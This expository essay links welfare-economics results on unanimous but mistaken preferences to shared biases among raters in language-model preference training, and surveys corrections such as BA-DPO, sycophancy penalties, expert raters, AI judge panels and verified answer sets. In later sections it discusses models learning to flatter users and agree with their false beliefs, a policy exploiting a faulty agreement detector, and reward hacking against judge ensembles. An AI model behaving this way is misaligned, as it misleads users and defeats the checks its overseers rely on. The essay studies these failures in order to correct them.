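The main argument for respecting unanimous preferences is that what a person prefers is better for that person, and whatever is better for everyone is better overall. The second premise is the unanimity principle stated in terms of welfare instead of preference, and it is hard to reject. Two well-known theorems show how much follows from it.

John Harsanyi proved the first in 1955, and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, restate it. Each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and so does society. Whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant:

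u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that society's utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two, and society's is likewise the average of its own. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportion, so society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. Harsanyi gave further conditions that make the weights positive.

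This proof holds whatever the utilities measure. If they represent preferences, the theorem gives a way to combine preferences, and calling the result welfare requires a further premise. Gilboa and colleagues point out that Harsanyi's framework also assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. Those probabilities don't have to be correct, so the treatment case fits the framework. With equal weights, a hundred people's utilities add up to 850 under the probability they believe and −200 under the true one.

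Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, use the principle to argue against counting anything other than people's utilities when judging a policy. The proof assumes that the method of judging responds continuously to changes in the amount of a single good, a condition that Kaplow and Shavell (2004) repeat in a reply under the same title. If a method takes account of something besides utilities, then there is some pair of situations in which everyone is equally well off, yet the method ranks the first higher. If everyone in the second situation then gets slightly more of a good they all want, everyone is better off there than in the first, but the method still ranks the first higher if the addition is small enough.

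The theorem's implications for shared error depend on what "utility" means. If it means welfare, a planner who approves the treatment because everyone wants it gives weight to something other than welfare and thereby makes everyone worse off. If it means only what people prefer, a planner who refuses the treatment violates the principle, but it is hard to see what is wrong with that when everyone benefits.

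Neither theorem supports the first step of the argument, the inference from what people prefer to what is better for them. That inference is usually reasonable, because people know their own circumstances and have a motive to judge them well. When a few people misjudge, others often disagree with them, so the preference isn't unanimous. When everyone makes the same error, the inference fails for all of them, and there is none of the dissent that would normally be a sign of a mistake.

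### People who agree for opposite reasons

Mongin (1997) objects to the preference version on different grounds. He imagines a poor country with old traditions whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that it will end a way of life they consider backward. The other group loves that way of life, expects little extra traffic and wants a bit more convenience. Mongin calls their agreement "spurious unanimity". An observer who wants a reason to build the bridge has to look at the people's own reasons, and these contradict each other.

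Gilboa and colleagues give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, which either could call off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man should prefer to fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%, and each puts his own chance at 85% or more. They can't both be right. If each had an even chance, fighting would be worth −2 to each of them. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. The men want opposite outcomes, and both prefer the duel only because they also disagree about who is likely to win.

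Raters can also prefer the same answer for conflicting reasons. Suppose two raters compare a confident answer with a hedged one, knowing that exactly one is correct. The first rater values correctness at 10 points, dislikes the confident style by 3 points and is 90% sure the confident answer is correct. Her expected advantage for it is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 3 = 5 points. The second rater values correctness at 1 point, likes the confident style by 2 points and thinks the confident answer has only a 10% chance of being correct, which gives 1 × (0.1 − 0.9) + 2 = 1.2 points. Both vote for the confident answer. If a developer averaged their probabilities and their tastes separately, the hedged answer would score half a point higher. Gilboa and colleagues mention a similar example by Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option but the other is better according to the panel's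 average beliefs and average values. Raiffa thought the panel should follow the averages.

Votes can't reveal this kind of unanimity, because they record which answer each rater chose and not why.

Mongin proved in 1995 that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, society can't in general both maximise expected utility and follow the Pareto principle, which requires it to respect every unanimous preference. The weaker form of the principle forces society to adopt a single person's probabilities or utilities, and the stronger form can't be satisfied at all. Later researchers have often tried to avoid this result by exempting spurious unanimity from the principle, where people prefer the same option only because their differences in belief and taste offset each other.

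Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and regret the second, sentimentalists the reverse, and both groups favour the bridge on balance. Mongin thinks that an observer still has no reason to endorse it. This version is less convincing, because each group gets something it wants more than what it gives up, as in any ordinary compromise. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a distinction that most people would probably agree with. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but distrust trade based on incompatible beliefs, because at least one of those beliefs may be mistaken.

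In shared error, unlike spurious unanimity, the people who want the treatment all have the same mistaken belief and the same reason for wanting it.

### Testing the repairs on the treatment

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the principle to options for which everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. This excludes the duel, so the men's agreement no longer counts in its favour, but it still covers the treatment, since everyone assigns the same 0.9. They prove that society satisfies the restricted principle exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to one. If everyone's probability is 0.9, any such sum is also 0.9. A planner who follows the restricted principle must therefore adopt the mistaken belief as well as accept the choice that results from it.

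Besides unanimity, the no-betting principle of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler requires that some single belief would justify the choice for every person if they all held it. No such belief exists for the duel, because it would have to give each duelist more than an 83% chance of winning, and the two chances must add up to 100%. For the treatment, a shared probability of 90% would justify everyone's choice.

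Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and ignore what people prefer under their own beliefs. They start from a bet between two economists about a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that it contains natural down, and Bob is 90% sure that it doesn't. The loser will pay the winner $100, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner will spend $50 on a new one. Each expects to make $35, although together they are certain to lose $50. A planner doesn't need to know who is right, because the total loss is the same under Joe's belief, Bob's belief and every weighted average of the two. The criterion ranks one option above another if it gives at least as much total welfare under all of these beliefs and more under at least one.

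When everyone holds the same belief, any weighted average of their beliefs is that belief, so the treatment passes the criterion. Brunnermeier and colleagues designed the criterion to detect losses from disagreement, and they acknowledge that it may miss losses from a mistake that everyone shares.

| Condition on respecting a preference | Duel | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers it | approved | approved |
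| Everyone prefers it and assigns the same probabilities | no verdict | approved |
| Everyone prefers it and one belief could justify it for all | no verdict | approved |
| It gives more total welfare under every mixture of their beliefs | rejected | approved |

Brunnermeier and colleagues also let a planner with outside knowledge widen the set of beliefs. Adding a probability of 0.2 isn't enough to reject the treatment, because the treatment is worth 8.5 points at one end of the set and −2 at the other. The criterion then leaves the options unranked, and in such cases they advise against intervening, so the treatment goes ahead. The planner may also remove beliefs known to be false, but rejecting the treatment would require removing every probability above one third, and a planner who can do that already knows not to use it.

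Allowing people to be unsure of their own probabilities does not solve the problem either. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) let each person hold a range of probabilities. In their example, France puts the chance of severe warming under a climate policy at 10% to 50%, and Britain puts it at 40% to 60%. If the European Commission has to respect every preference that both governments hold throughout their ranges, it may use only probabilities in the overlap, from 40% to 50%. If it has to respect such preferences only where the two governments' tastes also agree, it may use anything from 10% to 60%. When everyone's probability is exactly 0.9, both rules require society to use 0.9. Even if each person allowed for anything between 0.7 and 0.95, society still could not adopt the truth. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes a complementary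 condition, under which society's beliefs must include every combination of individual beliefs, so a planner who learned the truth could not discard 0.9.

A planner who assumes from the start that people's beliefs are distorted still can't tell a false consensus from a true one. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) analyses a planner with this worry, who considers other beliefs too but gives them less weight the further they are from the plausible ones. This planner ends up choosing one individual's belief as the reference point instead of averaging several. In the treatment case every individual's belief is 0.9, so the reference point is 0.9 whichever belief the planner chooses. A sufficiently worried planner would still refuse the treatment, but would refuse it just as firmly if it really did work 90% of the time, because this kind of caution lowers the planner's confidence in everything.

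An observer can detect one kind of unanimous mistake from the beliefs themselves. Mongin describes an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. An observer then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball reasons that the other ball is probably black, so the total is 90% likely to be odd. If both people say "odd", each has reasoned correctly, but the observer can infer that both drew white and that the total is certainly even.

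*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a general version of this complaint against the restriction to common beliefs. The restricted principle can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after pooling their information. The paper adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the restriction could also pool their information. In the urn case, each person's full beliefs rule out every possibility in which their own ball is black, so combining the two people's beliefs leaves only one possibility.

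Something similar could happen with raters. Suppose that a long answer makes ten claims, all false, and that ten raters are each an expert on a different one. Each spots one false claim, assumes that the other nine are true, and prefers the long answer to a short one with two obvious errors. The vote is unanimous, but all ten would change their minds if they told each other what they had found. Sharing findings would not help raters who all missed the same false claim because the answer was confidently worded. In the treatment case, too, pooling helps only if different people hold different pieces of the evidence, not if they all read the same misleading leaflet.

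### Correcting preferences before combining them

A planner can reject the treatment for the right reason by taking people's tastes as they are and getting the probabilities elsewhere. Mongin describes an "ex post school" of economists, including Peter Hammond, who combine people's utilities for the final outcomes with the planner's own probabilities. With the true probability of 0.2, this method gives −2 points per person.

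Mongin complains that the school doesn't explain where the planner's probabilities should come from, beyond advising the planner to use all relevant information. He also sees merit in an objection by John Broome and others that no outcome is ever final. A person may value "the treatment works" because of what they expect to happen afterwards, so a taste for an outcome can depend on further beliefs. A planner who corrects only beliefs therefore has to decide which parts of a preference are beliefs and which are tastes. The same difficulty arose with raters' preference for long answers.

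Other theories correct each person's whole preference. On an informed-preference view, what counts is what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Harsanyi later adopted this view, distinguishing the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have with full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. This makes the step from preference to welfare much more plausible but not certain, since a smoker may know all the risks and still prefer what is worse for him. Someone must also work out what people would want if they were informed. With votes, this means knowing what raters would choose without their shared error, which the votes themselves don't determine.

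In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that relies on actual choices where possible. Roughly, A is better than B for a person if that person never chooses B when A is available, however the options are presented. If the presentation changes the choice, the criterion leaves the options unranked. A planner may then discard some choices if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options.

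If people choose the treatment however it is presented, this criterion counts them as better off with it. If they refuse it after reading the correct trial results, their choices conflict, and the treatment stays unranked until the planner discards the uninformed choices. Brunnermeier and colleagues mention this kind of outside evidence as a way to establish that people's beliefs are distorted. The criterion can therefore correct a shared error only when something exposes the misunderstanding.

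Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and reject the idea that satisfying a preference is itself what makes someone better off. The evidence is strong when people are judging their own benefit, know the facts and are competent to weigh them, and weak when any of these conditions fails. On this view the treatment poses no paradox. Its popularity was a reason to think that it would help, and better evidence about how often it works overrides that reason. Unanimous preference is also evidence, but when everyone shares the same error, their agreement adds little to what one person's preference already shows.

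In *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, Segal and Zhou (2026) let the members of society make the corrections. People may think that others' preferences are wrong because they lead to harm, inefficiency or something morally unacceptable. The corrections form a grid in which each person has a row as a judge and a column as someone being judged. Each cell contains the judge's corrected version of that person's utility. In the paper's first method, each judge combines the cells in their own row, and society then combines the judges' results. In the second, society combines the cells in each column into one corrected preference per person, and then combines those preferences.

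The two methods can give different results. Suppose one judge gives Ann 0 and Ben 4, while another gives Ann 4 and Ben 0, and we average over judges but care only about the worse-off person. The first method takes the lower score from each judge and then averages, which yields 0. The second averages each person's scores and then takes the lower average, which yields 2. Segal and Zhou show that if the methods always lead to the same social ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities.

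In the treatment example, this approach depends on enough people seeing the mistake. When everyone believes 0.9, nobody corrects anything. If a share f of the people knew the truth and corrected everyone's utility, the average cell would be 8.5(1 − f) − 2f. That is negative only when f is above 81%, so even a modest majority who knew the truth would fail to stop the treatment.

### The objection from paternalism

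Segal and Zhou also consider people who think that a preference is wrong and that society should accept it anyway. There are good reasons for that position. An adult who chooses a treatment for their own body may have a right to choose badly, and a planner who withholds it can wrong them even if the planner is right about the medicine. This right doesn't depend on the choice being good for them, so showing that the choice is mistaken doesn't refute it. Unanimity strengthens the position in one respect, since nobody is having the treatment forced on them.

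But the right to choose is a reason to let people have the treatment, not a reason to think it is better. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler similarly argue only that society shouldn't cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. A unanimous vote can give a decision authority even if the voters were misinformed.

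Planners also make mistakes. Mudekereza opens with Cass Sunstein's remark that every bias found in individuals has a counterpart in the public sphere, and cites experimental evidence that policy professionals have biased beliefs. Suppose a planner thinks the treatment works 20% of the time, everyone else thinks it works 90% of the time, and one of these estimates is right. By the same arithmetic as before, refusing the treatment benefits people only if the planner is more than 81% likely to be right, because a mistaken refusal would harm them much more than a correct one would help them.

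Brunnermeier and colleagues respond to this worry by limiting what their planner may do. They call their approach "collective paternalism" because it applies to losses from conflicting beliefs within a group. The planner does not intervene when one person puts too much of her savings into one company's shares, since an observer could condemn her choice only by claiming to know better. They concede that this limit also leaves the planner unable to detect errors that everyone shares.

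Often the planner can take the milder step of publishing the trial results and asking people again. If they then refuse the treatment, the planner has overruled nobody. If they still want it, the case for treating their preference as a mistake is weaker, though they may just not believe the planner.

### Whether raters judge or have a stake

All of these arguments assume that the people expressing the preference will live with the outcome. Raters usually do not, because they mostly judge answers to other people's prompts. Even a perfectly informed and self-interested rater would reveal only which answer is better for the rater. The premise that people prefer what is good for them therefore has little bearing on these votes, whether or not they contain errors.

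Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* contrasts two ways to settle political disagreements. In social choice, no party is right or wrong, and the aim is to treat them all fairly. In collective decision-making, preferences can be correct or incorrect, and moral consideration is owed to the community that the decision will affect. A panel comparing two answers to a factual question is engaged in collective decision-making, so it owes a good answer to the person who asked and need not satisfy its members' preferences.

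Setting aside a rater's vote is not paternalistic towards the rater, because it doesn't interfere with the rater's life. The raters' votes also carry no democratic authority, because forty contractors hired to follow a company's instructions don't represent the people who will use the model, even when all forty agree.

Unanimous agreement among raters can still be good evidence that an answer is better, but misleading questions limit how strong that evidence can be. Suppose that one question in ten is misleading, the developer can't tell which ones, and each rater independently picks the better answer 80% of the time on ordinary questions and the worse answer 80% of the time on misleading ones. A single vote then makes it 74% likely that the chosen answer is better. Five unanimous votes raise this to 90%, and a thousand unanimous votes leave it at 90%.

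A developer who knows the size of a shared tilt can sometimes treat a majority vote as evidence against the answer it favours, as Mongin's observer does. With a tilt of 1.0 towards confidence, raters choose the confident one of two equally good answers 73% of the time (leaving aside differences between raters). If the confident answer gets only 60% of a large number of votes, the hedged answer is probably better. If it gets 95%, the confident answer is probably better. A developer who doesn't know the tilt can't tell from the majority alone whether it is evidence for or against the answer it favours.

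People who give a thumbs-up to an answer to their own message are choosing for themselves, so a developer who withholds flattery they enjoy has to answer the charge of paternalism. The best defence is probably that many of them would not want the flattery if they knew it was automatic, but this claim about informed preferences needs evidence. Raters are also close to being authorities on whether a joke is offensive or an explanation is pleasant to read, at least for people with similar tastes.

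Many votes combine a prediction with a value judgment. A rater who marks an answer about medication as harmful is partly predicting what patients would do with it and partly judging how much risk is acceptable. The prediction can be wrong even if every rater shares it, and a developer should drop it when the evidence contradicts it. The judgment about risk may deserve some deference, but mainly when it comes from the patients.

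## Ways to correct shared errors and the information each needs

Correcting a shared error always requires information that the votes do not contain, because the same votes could come from raters who are biased towards an attribute or from raters who are right to favour it. That information might be a decision about which features shouldn't count, judgments from a better-informed rater, the results of an automatic check or a set of verified answers.

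### Checking raters for consistency

More votes from the same people are the easiest information to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four checks. A developer can show a rater the same item on different days, reword it, swap the order of the responses, or compare the rater's answers to several items about the same value. They recommend dropping or down-weighting answers that vary on questions where nobody would have a real opinion, and redesigning the task when answers depend on its wording. Most preference datasets don't allow these checks because the same person rarely rates the same output twice, but even a small set of repeated items could help.

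These checks compare raters only with themselves, so they miss any error that a rater makes every time, such as misreading a word like "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding such misreadings by interviewing raters or testing whether different groups treat the same item differently. The group test would miss a misreading that every group shares.

Filtering by consistency can favour the more biased rater. Suppose that a rater with a tilt of 0.2 and a rater with a tilt of 1.8 each voted twice on the pair in the running example. The first would repeat their choice 51% of the time and the second 66% of the time, so a developer who kept the more consistent rater would keep the one who is usually wrong on this pair.

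### Estimating the tilt towards a named attribute

BA-DPO, the version of DPO that Ferrara and colleagues developed, lets a developer name an attribute and treat raters' preference for it as bias. DPO's loss on a vote is −log σ(u), where u is the winner's lead in implicit reward. BA-DPO adds a term:

Loss = −log σ( u + t_k · (a(y_w) − a(y_l)) )

As before, a indicates whether a response has the attribute, and t_k is rater k's tilt. The developer trains the policy and the tilts together, then keeps only the policy. If the dataset doesn't record who cast each vote, the developer can fit one tilt for all raters.

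The extra term changes how much the policy learns from each vote. Suppose the policy's implicit reward is the same for two responses, only one of which is confident, and the estimated tilt is 1.0. Ordinary DPO would weight a vote for either response at 0.5. BA-DPO weights a vote for the confident response at 0.27, because the tilt already explains much of that vote, and a vote for the other response at 0.73.

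Since votes do not determine the average tilt, the developer has to choose how much of the shared preference to count as quality. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice the anchor. By default they anchor to the starting policy, which means counting the shared preference as bias and keeping the attribute about as common as it was before training. The alternative is to set a target, such as signing half of all answers with a woman's name. Moving the attribute's frequency from p to a target s requires changing its reward by

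β · [ log(s / (1 − s)) − log(p / (1 − p)) ]

With β = 0.1, bringing a frequency of 96.7% down to 50% takes a change of −0.34.

The default anchor works because Ferrara and colleagues give the estimated tilt a much higher learning rate than the policy, so the tilt absorbs the shared preference first. The loss itself does not favour this anchor. When they quadrupled the policy's learning rate in one test, the share of bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for one attribute and from 84% to 55% for another.

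The method was tested on biases of known size by adding signatures to the responses in an existing dataset and simulating 60 raters. On average, these raters favoured first names associated with women and first names associated with Black Americans. The table shows the probability that a policy signs with such a name, for models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| | Woman's name, 0.5B | Black-associated name, 0.5B | Woman's name, 8B | Black-associated name, 8B |
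|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, one tilt per attribute | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Across the models and variants tested, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, with no loss in quality as scored by a separate reward model. The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated raters voted by the formula it assumes. The result was weakest for the attribute on which raters disagreed. A third of them leaned against Black-associated names on average, so the votes partly cancelled out, and the estimated tilt was only 0.62 to 0.68 when the true average was 1.13.

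For real raters, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer and the large model's 68 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing half might be too much or too little, since longer answers are sometimes better. The researchers therefore measured how much more accurately the policy's implicit reward predicted new votes on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. The gap under DPO was 13 percentage points for the small model and 9 or 10 for the large one, and BA-DPO reduced it to at most 5. The smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because if longer answers deserved some of the raters' preference, BA-DPO may have removed deserved credit too.

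The default anchor carries the same risk for any attribute, because it treats the whole shared preference as bias. Ferrara and colleagues describe choosing the attribute and anchor as a normative decision that cannot be derived from the votes.

BA-DPO also leaves in place any bias that the developer doesn't declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender of the names, the probability of a Black-associated name stayed at 0.99. The correction also removed only 28% of the gender shift, instead of about 90%, because the policy concentrated on Black women's names. This control was a single run, but it shows how an overlooked attribute can undo most of the correction for a declared one. R-DPO, an older method that penalises length, had a similar problem. At its published strength, it cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62%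 under DPO.

A target frequency can repair a policy that is already biased. Ferrara and colleagues took the small model after DPO and trained it further on pairs of its own answers that differed only in the signature. The average probability of a woman's name fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and that of a Black-associated name from 0.99 to 0.47. This required a decision that half is fair, but no votes. In one run, however, 69% of the signatures the policy actually wrote still used a Black woman's name, because the sampling procedure favours a few likely names.

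### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues correct the reward instead of the votes. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief, and look for the smallest λ that stops training from making such agreement more common.

As in their analysis of amplification, let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights, exp(r/β), of the starting policy's agreeing and correcting responses. Agreement grows only when m₁ is greater than m₀. A penalty of λ multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), so the two averages become equal when

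λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is already below m₀, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that the uncorrected reward would produce. The policy therefore keeps as much as possible of what it would otherwise learn.

If every agreeing response scores 1.0 higher than every correcting one, the right penalty is 1.0. When scores vary, the right penalty depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier example, where one agreeing response in 20 has an unusually high reward, it is zero at β = 1, 0.53 at β = 0.5 and 1.25 at β = 0.25, with lower β meaning stronger optimisation. A penalty tuned under weak optimisation would therefore be too small if the developer later optimised harder.

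The penalty prevents agreement with the user from rising but does not remove the raters' bias. In the earlier example where the bias shrinks the lead of correct answers from 1.5 to 0.5, training already makes agreement rarer, so the penalty is zero. The policy still corrects the user less often than it would if the raters were unbiased.

The method also needs a detector that can recognise, during training, when a response agrees with a user who is wrong. The developer therefore needs a source of truth as well as a way to measure agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activations to measure agreement. They expect any of these to be unreliable because users often only imply what they believe, and neutrality can be hard to tell from soft endorsement. A policy trained against a faulty detector may learn to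 exploit its faults.

They have not trained a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy when selecting the best of several responses. The result supports the general approach but doesn't show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder one.

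### Better-informed raters

Developers can also try to prevent errors by hiring experts or giving raters more help. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images and text, researchers hired experts in mathematics and 30 other subjects at $250 an hour. Three experts judged each item, and they agreed more often after the researchers instructed them to focus on major errors and omissions. Greater agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy, though experts are probably best at judging major errors.

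According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models often outperform non-experts, so only the best annotations improve them further. An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also suggests that better-informed judgements help more. Judgements from annotators who saw only a conversation and two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines and AI-generated notes on the task. However, the two groups of judgements covered different subsets of the data, and reward models trained on such subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the true benefit of the extra information could be much smaller or larger.

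*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested assistance on a task with an answer key. Online participants judged whether 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality human raters. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, which pooled an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Hard sentences may explain some of that shortfall, but pooling left many errors in place.

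An AI model with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

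Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much, a danger that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes. As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that steered them most towards an answer made them less accurate.

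This division of labour corrects the AI only where it is unsure. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no human checked, which is about three quarters of the errors left in the best version. If the AI confidently makes the same mistake on many sentences, no human will check any of them.

### Judges, principles and automatic checks

A developer can replace human votes altogether, for example by having a language model compare responses using written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model revises its own answers using such principles and then judges which of two answers follows them better. Those judgements supply the training signal for harmlessness. The principles set the criteria, but the model still has to work out which response meets them. A principle favouring accuracy won't help if the model,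 like the raters, mistakes a confident tone for accuracy.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider such methods, since a judge that follows explicit rules need not inherit raters' biases. But AI judges also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges often erred in the same direction. On those 51 items, 51% of the mistakes were judgments that two statements contradicted each other when they did not, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

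More capable judges make fewer errors but may share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each model was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.18 on the same pairs and were equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not help much. The correlation was 0.42 among frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

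The 0.56 figure may overstate how often these judges are wrong together. Suppose that 4% of the reference labels are wrong and that each judge errs independently on 4% of pairs. Each judge will then appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, because judges that correctly contradict the same wrong label are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among the ten open-weight judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation far less.

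Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors less correlated but does not necessarily make the majority verdict more accurate. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8. But on RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three best models alone were right on 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

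Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a developer can't find the shared part of judges' errors by looking at their scores. Their argument is much like the one about raters' average tilt.

Adding judges also does little to protect a developer who selects the best of many responses. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much a panel will overrate the selected response on average. If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the limit for the best of 64 responses is 2.2 points with five judges and 2.0 with a thousand.

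For some tasks, a program can check the result, as unit tests do for code and proof checkers do for formal proofs. In the running example, a program that compared each answer with the known correct one would reward the hedged answer whatever its tone.

An automatic check can still be wrong. Shapira and colleagues call a bias in the reward from such a check a specification failure, because a correct checker should distinguish good results from bad ones. If a set of unit tests omits a case, every program that fails only on that case gets full marks, and running the tests again will not reveal the mistake.

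By late 2026, developers have partly moved from human votes to these methods, but it is hard to say how far. Hossain and colleagues write that developers increasingly use language models to supervise other models, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that AI judges increasingly replace human evaluators, but neither paper gives a share for any company. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that automatic checks and synthetic data may eventually make human preferences less important, but they consider preference data still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. In those areas, a program usually can't check the answer.

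### What a few hundred verified answers can do

A small set of cases with verified answers can measure a shared error directly. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

random cases. The number is largest when p is one half, so 385 cases are enough to estimate any error rate to within five percentage points. It stays the same whether the full dataset has ten thousand votes or ten million. At the price *Multimodal RewardBench* paid, three experts spending ten minutes each on every case would cost about $48,000.

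An overall error rate does not show whether the errors are random or shared. In the earlier mixture, the two answers have the same tone in 70% of pairs, and the wrong answer is the confident one in the other 30%. Raters are wrong 45% of the time overall, which could easily be mistaken for noise. If the developer split the 385 cases by tone, the error rate would be about 38% (±6 points) on the roughly 270 matching pairs and 62% (±9 points) on the other 115. However, the developer would have to suspect that tone matters before making that split.

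A developer can also use verified answers to estimate the average tilt, which cannot be determined from votes alone. The developer picks pairs with one correct response and one confident response, which are the same response in half of the pairs. If correctness is worth 0.5 log-odds and the tilt is 1.0, raters choose the correct answer 82% of the time when it is confident and 38% of the time when it is hedged. These rates are 1.5 and −0.5 in log-odds, and half the difference between them is the tilt, 1.0. With 385 such pairs and one independent vote on each, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.23. This assumes that correct answers are equally easy to recognise in both halves, so the developer should match the questions for difficulty.

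BA-DPO could then use the measured tilt instead of the default anchor. Ferrara and colleagues propose a similar approach for future work, using a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased. Establishing that those raters are unbiased would again require verified answers or an assumption.

The reference labels need checking too. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in a single reference look exactly like an error that all the judges share. They suggest using two references whose mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' mistakes, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. A developer can measure the judges' errors against each reference and keep only the part that appears in both comparisons. This won't remove mistakes that the two references share.

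Verified labels seem more useful for measuring errors than for choosing a more elaborate voting rule. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets to choose between simple majority voting and three more elaborate rules, and they chose simple majority voting every time.

These methods work only where a verified answer exists. An expert can establish whether a medicine interacts with alcohol, but not whether a joke is too cruel or how much detail a reader should want. Asking experts about the last two gives the developer more opinions, perhaps better ones, but no independent way to measure their error. Agreement with a user is a mixed case, because the developer can check whether the user's claim is true but not how much comfort the reply should offer.

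A tilt measured on questions with known answers may also be smaller than the tilt on other questions. Raters probably rely on tone most when they have no other way to judge an answer, and they can often check easily verified answers themselves. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing questions that specialists have settled but raters could not look up in the time they have.
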